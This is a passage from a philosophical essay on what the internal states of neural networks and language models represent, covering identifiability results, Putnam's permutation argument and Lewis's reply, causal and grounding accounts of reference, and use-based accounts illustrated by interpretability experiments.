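An invertible linear map therefore relates the final states of the two models. The third step requires enough variety among the tokens, a condition that is easy to meet when a model has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand coordinates.

An ordinary linear probe works equally well on both models, because we can build *A*⁻¹ into its weights. But *A* may stretch some directions and shrink others, so the distances between activations can differ. At the final layer, two models with identical outputs must get the same score on a linear test like Gurnee and Tegmark's, but they could get different scores when we rank distances as Abdou and colleagues did.

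In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to models whose states have different numbers of coordinates. The linear map then relates only the parts of the states that affect the output. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns hold in all models with the same outputs or in none. In one such pattern, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

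In practice, no two trained models have exactly the same outputs, and nearly equal outputs don't guarantee that the models' states are even close to linearly related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed pairs of models whose outputs get closer and closer while their states stay far from any linear relation. The KL divergence between the outputs, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between the states after the best linear matching never rose above 0.001. This is possible because a model can rearrange its states in ways that affect only very unlikely labels, which barely changes the KL divergence.

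Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional states. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run and between cars and horses in another, although the classifiers performed about equally well. Their output probabilities were not especially close, so the example doesn't show that models with nearly equal outputs can differ in this way. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues later proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) that the states must be nearly linearly related if the models' raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, are close enough.

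None of this determines which target the states represent. The matrix *A* plays the same role as *g*. If *f* is the right assignment for one model, *f* ∘ *A*⁻¹ is right for the other. If the states of one model fit both colours and colour words, so do the corresponding states of the other.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if training produces the same one every time, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Their proof of structural identifiability assumes, among other things, that these factors are independent and that the process turning them into data roughly preserves distances. Even then, the order and signs of the factors are undetermined.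 Nelson and colleagues see no reasonable way to decide, for example, whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or right to left.

### Where the two kinds of symmetry meet

Suppose the price of cooling falls to £2 a degree, the same as heating. If we swap the two hidden units and swap the two inputs, every weight in the network is the same as before. On one reading, *x* is the temperature outdoors and unit 1 is heating. On another, *x* is the chosen temperature and unit 1 is cooling. The weights fit both readings equally well, so to choose between them we need to know which input comes from the thermometer. This is a real indeterminacy in what we can learn from the weights, because the network's symmetry corresponds to a symmetry of the target. At the old prices, the second reading would have swapped the costs of heating and cooling.

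The symmetries of modular addition go further, because they also exchange the numbers in the questions and answers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes another such case, in which exchanging common tokens in a way that preserves their associations, or shifting every position by the same amount, rotates the residual stream. This rotation accompanies a change in the model's input, so it isn't only a change of description.

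Coordinates also matter when a researcher's method depends on them. For example, someone who looks for colour one coordinate at a time might find it in coordinate 17 of the residual stream, but after a rotation it could be spread over thousands of coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that something in the architecture makes special. ReLU makes the coordinates of hidden units special because rotating before it can give a different result from rotating after it. If two hidden units have inputs (5, −5), applying ReLU and then a quarter turn gives (0, 5), but applying the quarter turn first gives (5, 5).

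The residual stream has no such function, but in practice its coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that individual coordinates respond to similar things in separately trained models, possibly because each receives most of its input from a few hidden units. This is some reason to examine single coordinates, but it doesn't make each one a vehicle. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that features a sparse autoencoder identified in one small language model carried over to separately trained copies only after a rotation aligned the coordinates.

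### Which pattern is the vehicle

So far we have assumed that we know which states do the representing. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that neuroscientists often don't. When a neuron responds to a stimulus, the vehicle (the state that does the representing) might be each spike, the sequence of spikes or the rate of firing, and it might belong to that one neuron or to a whole population. To show that a pattern is real, researchers try to find it again at another time, in another animal or with another instrument. But no two brains have exactly the same cells and connections, so researchers need a standard for when two patterns count as the same.

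In practice, neuroscientists ignore some of the detail, for example by smoothing a sequence of spikes or averaging over a group of cells. Mace builds on criteria that Shea proposed in 2007 for artificial networks. By these criteria, a type of vehicle should reflect how the network performs its task, abstract from particular weights and activations, be available to other networks trained on the same task, and help explain success on new examples. Mace thinks that grouping patterns in this way is good science but doesn't prove that the groups are the brain's own vehicles, since it might merge patterns that the brain treats differently. This is a problem for philosophers such as Egan, who let content depend partly on our interests but hold that vehicles are real regardless of those interests.

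Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, so they avoid Mace's worries about imprecise instruments. They still have to choose which combination of activations to treat as the vehicle, and that choice can change the target. In the heating network at its original prices, unit 1 alone matches the degrees of heating needed, unit 1 minus unit 2 matches the gap between the chosen and outdoor temperatures, and 2 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2 matches the cost. A linear probe could recover all three perfectly from the two units' activations.

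## Whether a proposed tie-breaker is just more theory

When heating and cooling cost the same, the weights of the heating network fit two readings, and we can choose between them by finding out which input comes from the thermometer. This is a causal tie-breaker. Putnam's objection to any tie-breaker, causal or not, was that we have to explain how it works in words such as "comes from", and a permutation can reinterpret those words along with all the others. The explanation is then just more theory, and it fits the unwanted readings as well as the intended one.

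### How the reply works

Button and Walsh discuss the reply using one of Putnam's own examples. Suppose there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and let *h* exchange each cat with a cherry while leaving everything else in place, including people and words. An obvious objection to reading "cat" as true of cherries is that cats cause people to use the word and cherries don't. But we can define a relation cause\*, which holds between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) exactly when *x* causes *y*, and define refer\* in the same way. If we now read "cause" as cause\* and "refer" as refer\*, the objection itself changes its meaning:

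| Sentence | What it means on the new reading |
|---|---|
| "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" | Cherries cause\* people to say "cat" |
| "Cherries don't cause people to say 'cat'" | Cats don't cause\* people to say "cat" |
| "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to say it" | "Cat" refers\* to whatever causes\* people to say it |

Each sentence keeps its truth value, so people could accept a causal theory of reference, word for word, even if their word "cat" applied to cherries.

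For any proposed tie-breaker *C*, the argument runs as follows:

1. *C* can fix reference only if we add a description of *C*, and of how it fixes reference, to the theory we already accept.
2. If the enlarged theory is true on one interpretation, it is also true on permuted interpretations, which assign different things to "cat" and to the words that describe *C*.
3. Any interpretation that makes the whole theory true is as correct as any other.
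4. Therefore, *C* does not fix reference.

Fletcher (2016), in *Arguing about Realism*, quotes Putnam's 1980 conclusion that the problem of how a whole representation refers can't be "solved by developing a more and better empirical theory".

The second step uses the Permutation Theorem again. Timothy Bays proposed two ways for a realist to resist the mathematics in Putnam's arguments. The realist could reject the set theory that Putnam used to construct the alternative interpretations, or accept it and point out that the alternatives fit only the old theory and not the new, larger one. In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button replies that the permutation argument needs too little mathematics for either response to work. The realist has to explain instead why the permuted interpretation isn't the intended one.

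Sher points out in *The model-theoretic argument* that some words keep their reference however we permute the objects: "is identical to" still refers to identity, and "non-empty" still refers to the non-empty sets. But these words, unlike "cause", describe structure, which was never in doubt.

### Stating a constraint and meeting it

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, rejected the first step. If causation constrains reference, a correct interpretation has to respect the causal connections themselves, not just make our statements about causation true. The cherry interpretation satisfies the causal theory, since it makes "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" true. But it violates the causal constraint, because it assigns "cat" to cherries, which don't cause people to say "cat" and only cause\* them to say it.

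If causation limits what "cat" can refer to, it does so whether or not anyone has stated or believes a causal theory of reference. Lewis credited this point to Michael Devitt, who had made it in defence of a causal constraint. Similarly, a low bridge limits the height of lorries whether or not it has a sign. If the sign gives the maximum height as 3 m and drivers start reading "m" as a longer unit, the sign will seem to allow taller lorries, but those lorries still won't fit.

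This seems to me a complete answer to the claim that no tie-breaker could work. It doesn't support any particular tie-breaker, though, and Lewis's reason for thinking one exists was indirect. If reference depended only on making our total theory true, Putnam would be right that an ideal theory cannot be false. Lewis found that conclusion unbelievable and inferred that something else must constrain reference, even if we never find out what.

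That inference concerns a stronger claim than the one about cats and cherries. Wolfgang Schwarz stresses that Lewis wanted to save the possibility that our total theory is false, not to settle what the parts of sentences refer to. Permuting what the words of a true theory refer to never makes a sentence false, so we could reject Putnam's claim about ideal theories and still be unsure whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries. The distinction between stating a constraint and meeting it applies to both problems, but Lewis's confidence that some constraint exists comes only from the problem about ideal theories.

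Lewis also asked why people find the "just more theory" reply so tempting. One answer is that we seem to be in charge of our own language. If "cat" refers to cats only because we have decided that reference should follow causal connections, that decision is one more thing we say or think, and a permutation can reinterpret it. Lewis concluded that what we say and think does not settle what we refer to, or even how reference is settled.

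For this reason, Lewis warned causal theorists not to replace their constraint with a description. A speaker who intends "elm" to refer to "whatever tree causes me to say 'elm'" has only added to the theory. Lewis himself preferred such causal descriptions to a causal constraint, so he needed a different constraint. He chose naturalness. Some things, he held, are better candidates for reference than others because they belong to real kinds.

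### Why neither side can win

Putnam could answer that Lewis has assumed what was in question. When Lewis says that an interpretation must respect causation itself, he relies on the word "causation" to pick out causation and not causation\*. Lewis anticipated this objection. In the debate he describes, a challenger asks how our words can refer determinately, a respondent offers a constraint, and the challenger asks what makes the words in that answer refer determinately. Repeating the constraint begs the question, and offering a new one invites the same challenge. The respondent can't win under these rules, but may still have described the correct constraint, in words that refer determinately because of that constraint.

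On Fletcher's account, Putnam thinks the realist can give no principled reason why one interpretation is right and must therefore appeal to a magical relation. Putnam called Lewis's talk of privileged classes "spooky". But he allowed that philosophers who believe in a supernatural grasp of objects escape the argument, though he considered their view unscientific. Lewis asked how such a grasp of a cat could do better than holding the cat in our hands. If a permutation can reinterpret "causes", it can reinterpret "grasps" too. Lewis suggested that these philosophers may escape because they deny that we interpret our own language, but then someone who believes only in ordinary causes can deny that too.

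According to Button, Putnam argued that a certain kind of realist is committed to the absurd result that "cat" might refer to cherries, and so should give up that kind of realism. This realist believes that the world is largely independent of our minds, that truth is correspondence between words and things, and that even an ideal theory might be radically false. Putnam is often misread as accepting the absurd result himself, which makes his side look weaker than it is. He agreed that "cat" refers to cats, so insisting that it does doesn't answer his argument.

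Button takes a position between the two sides. He and Walsh write that if causation does fix reference, then reading "causation" as something else is a misinterpretation with no philosophical significance. But he began *The Limits of Realism* hoping to show that metaphysics belongs with magic, and reports that he only partly succeeded. He rejects both the realism that Putnam attacked and its direct opposite, and offers little to replace them. In *Brains in vats and model theory*, he holds that Putnam's work on permutations defeats the sceptic about reference and also forces us to reject some initially plausible picture of how we relate to the world.

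Devitt thought the dispute mattered less than Putnam supposed, because he took realism to be a claim about what exists independently of minds, and truth to have "nothing at all" to do with it. Fletcher accepts this but argues that if our words were radically indeterminate, we could not describe that independent world accurately.

Lewis came to see the argument as a stalemate. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, in *David Lewis's Place in the History of Late Analytic Philosophy*, quote an August 1991 letter to the philosopher Jack Smart in which Lewis saw no hope of beating Putnam, because in philosophy "it's too easy to force a draw". A University of Manchester summary of Lewis's correspondence says he thought Barry Taylor was probably right that neither side could defeat the other without circularity. Hodesdon (2018) argues that Putnam wanted to expose the fact that the realist's defence can't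 count against the opposing view, and that he concluded we should undercut the debate rather than try to win it.

A draw still leaves open the possibility that a tie-breaker such as causation or use fixes reference. Putnam's reply shows only that nobody can prove that it does to someone who won't let any word in the proof keep its ordinary meaning.

### Interpreting a network in an established language

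So far, the interpreters have been interpreting themselves. Researchers who interpret a network already have a language, which they are not trying to interpret.

In an example from Lewis's paper, a detective suggests that one person committed a series of crimes and calls that person "Jack the Ripper". The words for the crimes already refer to something, so the description may fit one person, several or none. Lewis thought that new words often get their reference in this way. The problem arises only when we try to introduce our entire vocabulary at once, because no older words are left to limit the possible interpretations.

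A network's states are like the detective's new name. Suppose again that there are four states and four stations, that each station sends the network a signal, and that someone proposes that a state stands for the station whose signal switches it on. If the signal from *A* switches on *p*, this tie-breaker favours the original assignment over the relabelled one, in which *p* stands for *B*. A critic could save the relabelled assignment only by reinterpreting "switches on", but that is an English phrase, and we were only permuting what the network's states stand for.

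It also makes little sense to say that the network has decided how its states should refer, so Lewis's explanation of why the "just more theory" reply tempts us when we think about our own words doesn't apply to the network.

Language models complicate this because they can produce sentences about reference. Suppose a model writes that one of its states refers to London because of the causal history of the word "London". That sentence is part of the system we are trying to interpret. Requiring an interpretation to make the sentence true doesn't settle what the state refers to, because we can reinterpret "refers" and "causal" in the same way as before. The sentence might still be evidence if the model can reliably detect the facts it reports, but then those facts would be the tie-breaker rather than the sentence.

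An established language also leaves some alternatives open. In another of Lewis's examples, the detective names two murderers, Jack and Jill, and says what each did. If the detective had said only that Jack and Jill committed the crimes together, we might identify the couple without knowing which was Jack. The two ways of assigning the names would be symmetry alternatives, like the two directions along the railway line. Lewis also accepted that a new word can refer equally to two candidates, citing Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. He considered this indeterminacy moderate because the rival interpretations have a great deal in common.

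### What we may take for granted

On one view, we may take the meanings of our own words for granted when we ask what a network represents. We then ask whether, if "colour", "word" and "cause" mean what we ordinarily take them to mean, the network's states stand for colours or for the use of colour words. Sher's account of theories supports this approach. A theory of reference already contains meaningful words, whereas a mere pattern of true and false sentences, or a set of sentences without meanings, can't determine what "cat" refers to. Sher proposes that we take "cause" from other theories, use it to build a theory of reference, and later use that theory to re-examine "cause". We have to hold some meanings fixed at each stage, but not always the same ones.

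The opposing view is that the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the researcher's language. If nothing makes the English word "causes" stand for causation, then nothing makes "*p* stands for the station that causes it to switch on" express any particular claim about *p*. This is consistent, but it gives the sceptic no reason to prefer *B* or to tell the researcher to withdraw the sentence "*p* stands for *A* and not for *B*". Like the results of the accuracy test, that sentence stays true if we apply the same permutation to what all English words refer to. The doubt also isn't specific to networks, since if nothing determines which station "*A*" refers to, the same is true of the station names in a railway timetable.

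If we take it for granted that our own words refer, any of the proposed tie-breakers (causal history, use, naturalness or agreement among networks) could make a network's state represent colours rather than colour words. We could also argue that a language model's states inherit their targets from the words in its training text, since much of that text is in our own language. But we couldn't then use the model to explain how words come to refer, because we would already have assumed that they do.

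If we accept the sceptic's view, whole sentences still have truth values, so it remains true or false that a tie-breaker favours colours over colour words. But it doesn't follow that the tie-breaker gives a state a determinate target. Arguments that a network inherits reference from its training text also fail, because the words in that text would have no determinate reference either.

On either view, we can't dismiss one tie-breaker as just more theory and keep another. Someone who rejects causal history because a permutation can reinterpret "cause" has to reject use and naturalness too, since it can reinterpret "use" and "natural" just as easily.

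I think we should take our own words for granted when we interpret a network. We can describe both colours and colour words in English and still not know which of them a state represents. That uncertainty doesn't come from doubts about English, so resolving those doubts wouldn't end it. Putnam's question about our own language is therefore separate from the question about the network, though this doesn't refute him.

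According to Button and Walsh, Putnam wanted his opponents to explain both what makes one interpretation preferable to another and why the preferable one should count as giving the reference. Taking English for granted helps only with the first, so the second part of his challenge remains. Suppose we find that people's experience of colours shaped the text that a model learned from, while later layers use the resulting states only to predict which words come next. The states' history may favour the interpretation on which they represent colours, while their use may favour the one on which they represent colour words. The history and the use are both facts about the network whatever we call them, so a defender of either tie-breaker has to explain why that fact should decide what the states are about.

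## Causal history and information in the training data

On the simplest causal account, state *p* stands for station *A* if the signal from *A* switches *p* on. The reversed assignment, in which *p* stands for *D*, fits the structure equally well, but the signal from *D* never switches *p* on. A language model receives only text, not signals from stations or cities, so it is harder to say what its states are causally connected to.

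### What produces a state

On a causal account, a state is about whatever reliably produces it. Informational accounts start from correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, so a fire is more likely when there is smoke. On some informational accounts, what a state is about depends on what it correlates with now, and on others it depends on what the state carried information about while the system was learning it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of cells in V1, a visual area of the brain, which become active when there is an edge in front of the animal. They add that correlation can't be sufficient for representation, since smoke correlates with fire without representing it.

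A causal account easily excludes a distant domain that merely has the right structure. The four lowest floors of an office block match the network's four states as well as the stations do, but no floor has ever affected the network. Or suppose a planet in another galaxy has towns laid out exactly like the 39,585 places that Gurnee and Tegmark used. Its map would fit Llama-2's activations as well as ours does, but nothing on that planet influenced the training text.

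### Two worlds with the same text

Suppose we train a small network on a notebook with lines such as "Ash Birch 4", "Birch Cedar 3" and "Ash Cedar 7". In one world, Ash, Birch and Cedar are villages along a road, and a surveyor wrote down the distances between them in kilometres. In another, they are barrels in a cellar, and a brewer wrote down the differences between their temperatures in degrees. The two notebooks happen to be identical.

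If both networks start with the same weights and receive the lines in the same order, they end up with the same weights. Each learns to place the names along a line in activation space. But every word had a different use in the two worlds, even the numerals, which stood for kilometres in one and degrees in the other. On a causal account, the first network's states are about villages and the second's are about barrels.

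These contents are real rivals by the accuracy test. If a landslide forces traffic between Ash and Birch onto a 6-kilometre detour, the first network is out of date but the second is not.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use Putnam's Twin Earth to explain why many philosophers think reference depends on history. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids people used it for.

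A defender of the causal account concludes that we can't find a network's targets in its weights. Photographs of identical twins can match in every detail and still be of different people. Likewise, a probe trained to predict the villages' positions would do just as well as one trained to predict the barrels' temperatures. To identify the target, a researcher would have to find out who wrote the notebook and why.

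Someone who thinks content should explain what a network does will instead conclude that the two networks represent the same thing. They give the same answers by the same internal steps, so whatever explains those answers must be common to both. That could be the pattern of gaps or the text of the notebook, but not villages or barrels.

The two sides can agree about every weight and every historical fact. The second view makes it harder to explain why the landslide makes the first network's answers wrong. A defender of that view can reply that the answers are wrong only for someone who uses them to plan a journey, but then what the network represents depends on how people use its answers.

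### The octopus and the history of words

The same question arises for ordinary language in Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages over an undersea cable. The octopus learns to imitate the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller argued that it would not know what "coconut" means because it couldn't connect the word to coconuts. They also expected it to fail when someone asked a new question, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

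Coelho Mollo and Millière dropped that prediction in their 2023 version because language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. They assumed instead that nobody ever notices the switch. The argument then depends entirely on the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts.

But coconuts are part of the octopus's causal history. The castaways sent messages about coconuts because they had seen or eaten some, and the octopus learned from those messages. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about language models by comparing two copies of the false sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants happen to trace one copy in the sand, and Luke, a logic student, texts the other after reading a one-line article that makes the claim.

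Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke's only real belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Luke's message is still about Peano, which is why it is false. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this difference to the history of Luke's word "Peano", which goes back through other people's uses of it to Peano himself. A language model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history.

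This is a good reply to the argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings of symbols. But it doesn't show that the words do refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim it does. They leave open whether a model belongs to our speech community in the way that reference requires.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Saul Kripke's account of names to argue that a model's names refer. On this account, someone first fixes what a name refers to, usually by pointing or giving a description, and other people then pass the name on in a chain. Kripke held that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did, so someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not continued the chain.

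Mallory objects that a chatbot has no such intentions. Koch accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that Kripke introduced the intention only to keep new uses of a name in line with old ones. In a language model, training keeps them in line, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts do.

Ostertag is more doubtful in *Language Models and Externalism*, because on Kripke's view the speaker's intention helps determine what a name refers to. Cojocariu (2026) rejects the whole approach in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holding that organisms achieve grounding by experiencing a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection to the world but doesn't create it.

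### Words are not internal states

Like Koch, Mandelkern and Linzen ask about the words a model produces, not its internal states. A program could count how often each word follows each other word in a collection of texts and then generate sentences from those counts. Like a language model, it would continue the patterns in its training text, though crudely, so Koch's argument seems to imply that its word "Obama" would refer to Obama. We might accept this, since a photocopied letter is still about the people it mentions, even though nothing inside the photocopier represents them. So even if a language model's words refer, it doesn't follow that its activations represent the same things.

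Coelho Mollo and Millière do ask about internal states. Their title adapts the "symbol grounding problem", which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 by asking whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They found that researchers use "grounding" in five senses:

| Sense | What it connects the representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
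| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another person in the conversation understands by the word |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly to the world. The other four kinds connect it to further representations, so we still have to ask what those are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

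The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have a suitable causal or informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying information about that thing. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the resulting contents may not match human concepts at all. A model could then produce the word "dog", which refers to dogs, using states that group animals quite differently from how humans do.

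### Which link in the chain is the target

Suppose a language model has a state that becomes active for text about London. The city affected people, who wrote about it, and a program turned their writing into tokens for training. The state carries information about every link in that chain, so this information alone doesn't explain why the state should be about the city and not the writing.

We can't answer by choosing the link about which the state carries the most information. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *T* the text and *S* the state of the network. Their mutual information, *I*, measures how many bits we learn about one by observing the other. If *W* affects *S* only through *T*, a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that

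*I*(*W*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A diarist records rain or no rain with 90% accuracy, and a network's state copies the entry perfectly. The state carries one bit of information about the entry but only roughly 0.53 bits about the rain. The rule would therefore always rank the text at least as high as the weather.

The same rule would make our visual experiences about patterns of light on the retina rather than trees, which is a good reason to reject it. Choosing the earliest cause is no better, because the network's state that represents London is not about the Romans who founded the city.

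A more promising rule is to look for what the inputs that produce a state have in common. If "London", "Londres" and "the capital of the United Kingdom" all produce the same state, the state isn't about any one of those phrases. Conversely, a token such as "kiwi" can produce different states depending on whether the text is about birds or fruit. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT in which the activations for an ambiguous word clustered by sense.

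This is evidence that such states track more than individual tokens. But they could still be tracking patterns of word use, because people also write about birds and fruit differently. Likewise, phrases for London tend to occur with "Thames" and "Westminster".

In Kripke's account, the chain for "London" ends with the thing people named. It ends there because of the human practice of naming, not because of the flow of causes or information alone. If we take human language for granted, we can use this account to say what the word refers to. To extend it to the network's state, we also need a reason to think that the state inherits its target from the word.

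Even when we know where a causal chain ends, several things may be present there. In 2025, Ostertag raised this problem for the claim that history alone determines reference. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since there was no XYZ on Earth. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen, because oxygen was present whenever people encountered H₂O.

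Ostertag doubts that chemists' use of "water" could settle the matter, even though the rest of us defer to them. Chemists also use the word in the presence of oxygen, so we would have to look at when they apply it to pure samples. But they ask for glasses of drinking water like anyone else, and what they count as water in the laboratory depends on the experiment. We would need to know which of their uses count, and we can't learn that from history alone.

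Ostertag's argument doesn't show that models can't refer, since he accepts that nothing in principle would prevent it if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers. Structure might also help. People drink water, swim in it and watch it freeze, and they describe oxygen very differently, so matching those relations would favour H₂O over oxygen. This works because water and oxygen have different structures. Structure helps less with colours and colour words, which have similar structures and are both in the network's causal history.

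### Error, absence and fiction

Luke's message shows that a causal account can explain how someone says something false about the right person. Explaining how a state can respond to the wrong thing is harder. Suppose a state usually becomes active for text about Sydney in Australia but sometimes for text about Sydney in Nova Scotia. If the state is about whatever produces it, it is about both cities, so neither response is a mistake.

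The training text probably mentioned both cities, and nobody separated the correct examples from the misleading ones. This makes it hard to say that the state is about whatever it carried information about during training, and to count later exceptions as errors.

Koch discusses a proposal by Gareth Evans that might help, in which a name refers to the dominant source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to this information is its statistics about the words that surround the name. If most of those statistics came from writing about the Australian city, the name refers to that city, and responding to the Canadian one is a mistake. The proposal handles rare confusions well but gives no clear answer when the sources are evenly balanced. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely instead on selection during training, so their account of error depends partly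 on success at tasks.

Representing things one has never encountered is less of a problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts can be about it because they learned of it from others. A language model depends on such testimony for almost everything, but it differs from people in this respect only in degree.

Fictional things are harder for a causal theory to handle. The history of "Sherlock Holmes" goes back to Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, not to a detective. A causal theorist could say that a model's state for Holmes has no target, or that its target is a character in the stories. If the target is the character, the causal chain ends in text, which for London is only an intermediate link. We therefore have to know that Holmes is fictional before we can decide where the chain ends.

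### Reaching things the network has never encountered

If each state needs its own causal link to what it represents, no state can represent something that left no trace in the training data. Suppose a network arranges years along a curve, and its training text mentions 1741 and 1743 but contains nothing about 1742. The point halfway between the states for 1741 and 1743 still seems to represent 1742. We can explain this if causal links fix what those two states represent and position along the curve represents time.

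Structure can greatly reduce the number of causal links needed. On a flat map, a place's distances from any three places that don't lie on a line fix its position. Links to three cities could therefore be enough for thousands of places, if the distances in the network matched the real ones exactly. Real networks match them only roughly, so they would need more links.

Patel and Pavlick tested something similar in 2022, in an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. They drew small grids in text characters and gave language models a few examples linking positions in the grid to words such as "left" or "north". The largest model, GPT-3, could then use related words that were not in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grids, but smaller models could not. GPT-3 evidently needed only a few links to apply a whole set of directions, although it had already learned a lot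 about how people use those words.

This supports a combined account, in which causal history connects some states to the world and structure extends the connection to others. But any uncertainty about the first connections extends to the others too. A new state stands for a place if closeness between states represents distance, but for a pattern of word use if closeness represents how often names occur together. Both distance and word use shaped the training, so we still need a reason to choose one interpretation.

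### Images and robot bodies

Training on images adds a causal route that doesn't pass through words. If the same state responds to photographs of violet flowers and to the word "violet", the colour is a more plausible common cause than word use alone. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière argued in 2023 that images aren't enough. They considered CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions, and saw nothing in its training that gave its states the function of tracking the world. They made a similar argument about SayCan, a 2022 robot system, because the success or failure of the robot's actions didn't affect the training of its language model.

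In a recent blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on images, language, body positions and actions together. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training preserves at least some of the resulting states because they help the robot act successfully. Their argument is based on how the models learn and doesn't measure what the states represent, but it gives a reason to treat objects as the targets of some of those states.

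When such a robot picks up a cup, light from the cup reaches its camera and affects its states, and those states guide its hand to the cup. This connection doesn't depend on anyone having written about the cup. We can still ask whether a state is about the cup or about the camera image. To represent enriched uranium or the year 1742, the robot would still depend on what people have written.

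## Downstream use as what fixes the target

The robot can grasp the cup only if the cup is where the robot's internal states place it. This suggests another tie-breaker, which is that a state's target is whatever the state has to match for the system to succeed at its task.

### Using a match

To find the shortest walk across Oxford, someone can trace several routes on a map, measure each in centimetres and choose the shortest. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, used this example to explain what it takes to exploit a structural match. The walker uses distances between marks on the map, and the method works because they correspond to distances on the ground. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Shea proposed that an isomorphism can help determine content only if a system uses it, and Shea (2018) included this proposal in a general theory of representation.

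Iwan Williams applies this theory to language models and borrows one of Shea's examples of an unused match. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and we might be able to pair them with things in a person's surroundings so that the colours preserve some relation among those things. The colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. In Williams's own example, distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if later processing responds to the distances in the brain, the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog catches its prey.

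Williams therefore divides exploitation into two conditions. Let *V* be a relation among the vehicles and *H* a relation in the proposed target.

1. **Causal sensitivity:** later processing responds to *V*, so changing how the vehicles are related changes what the system does.
2. **Success relevance:** how well the system performs its task depends on how closely *V* matches *H*.

Neuron colours fail the first condition, and asteroids fail the second.

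Many interventions on networks test only whether individual states matter, which is not enough to establish causal sensitivity. When Engels and colleagues moved the state for Monday to Thursday's point on the ring, the model answered as if the day were Thursday. This shows that the model uses the state, but it could be looking up each day separately, without using the order of the ring. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, converts months to numbers before adding, so a ring of months could match the year well without being used to calculate the answer.

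Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* gives a similar case from the brain. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so V1 is laid out like a map. One explanation is that this layout keeps connections short and saves energy. If that is its only benefit, we could move the cells around without changing their connections, and the animal would see just as well.

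### Adding a vector to find a capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provide some evidence that language models use relations among their states in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT2-Medium one worked example, such as France and Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland. When they converted each layer's activations into a prediction, the top candidate was "Poland" until layer 19, where "Warsaw" replaced it. That layer's feedforward block, which processes each token's activations separately, caused the change by adding a vector.

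Merullo and colleagues then put the saved vector into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as a repeated string of unrelated words ending in "China". On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd in the model's predictions, and it came top in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which they suggest is because the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals. Occasionally a different city came top, such as Vienna for Armenia. A vector for capitalising words did better, with the correct word coming top 53.5% of the time and no effect in only 4% of cases. In GPT-J, a larger model, capitalising worked well again, but the effect on capital cities was weaker.

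If the same vector leads from China to Beijing and from Poland to Warsaw, the two pairs must be related in roughly the same way in activation space, and the output must depend on that relation. This is some evidence of causal sensitivity, but the failures show that the relation is at most part of how the model finds capitals. Williams also suggests that the model might compute the step from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland, but he calls this speculative, and the experiments did not test it.

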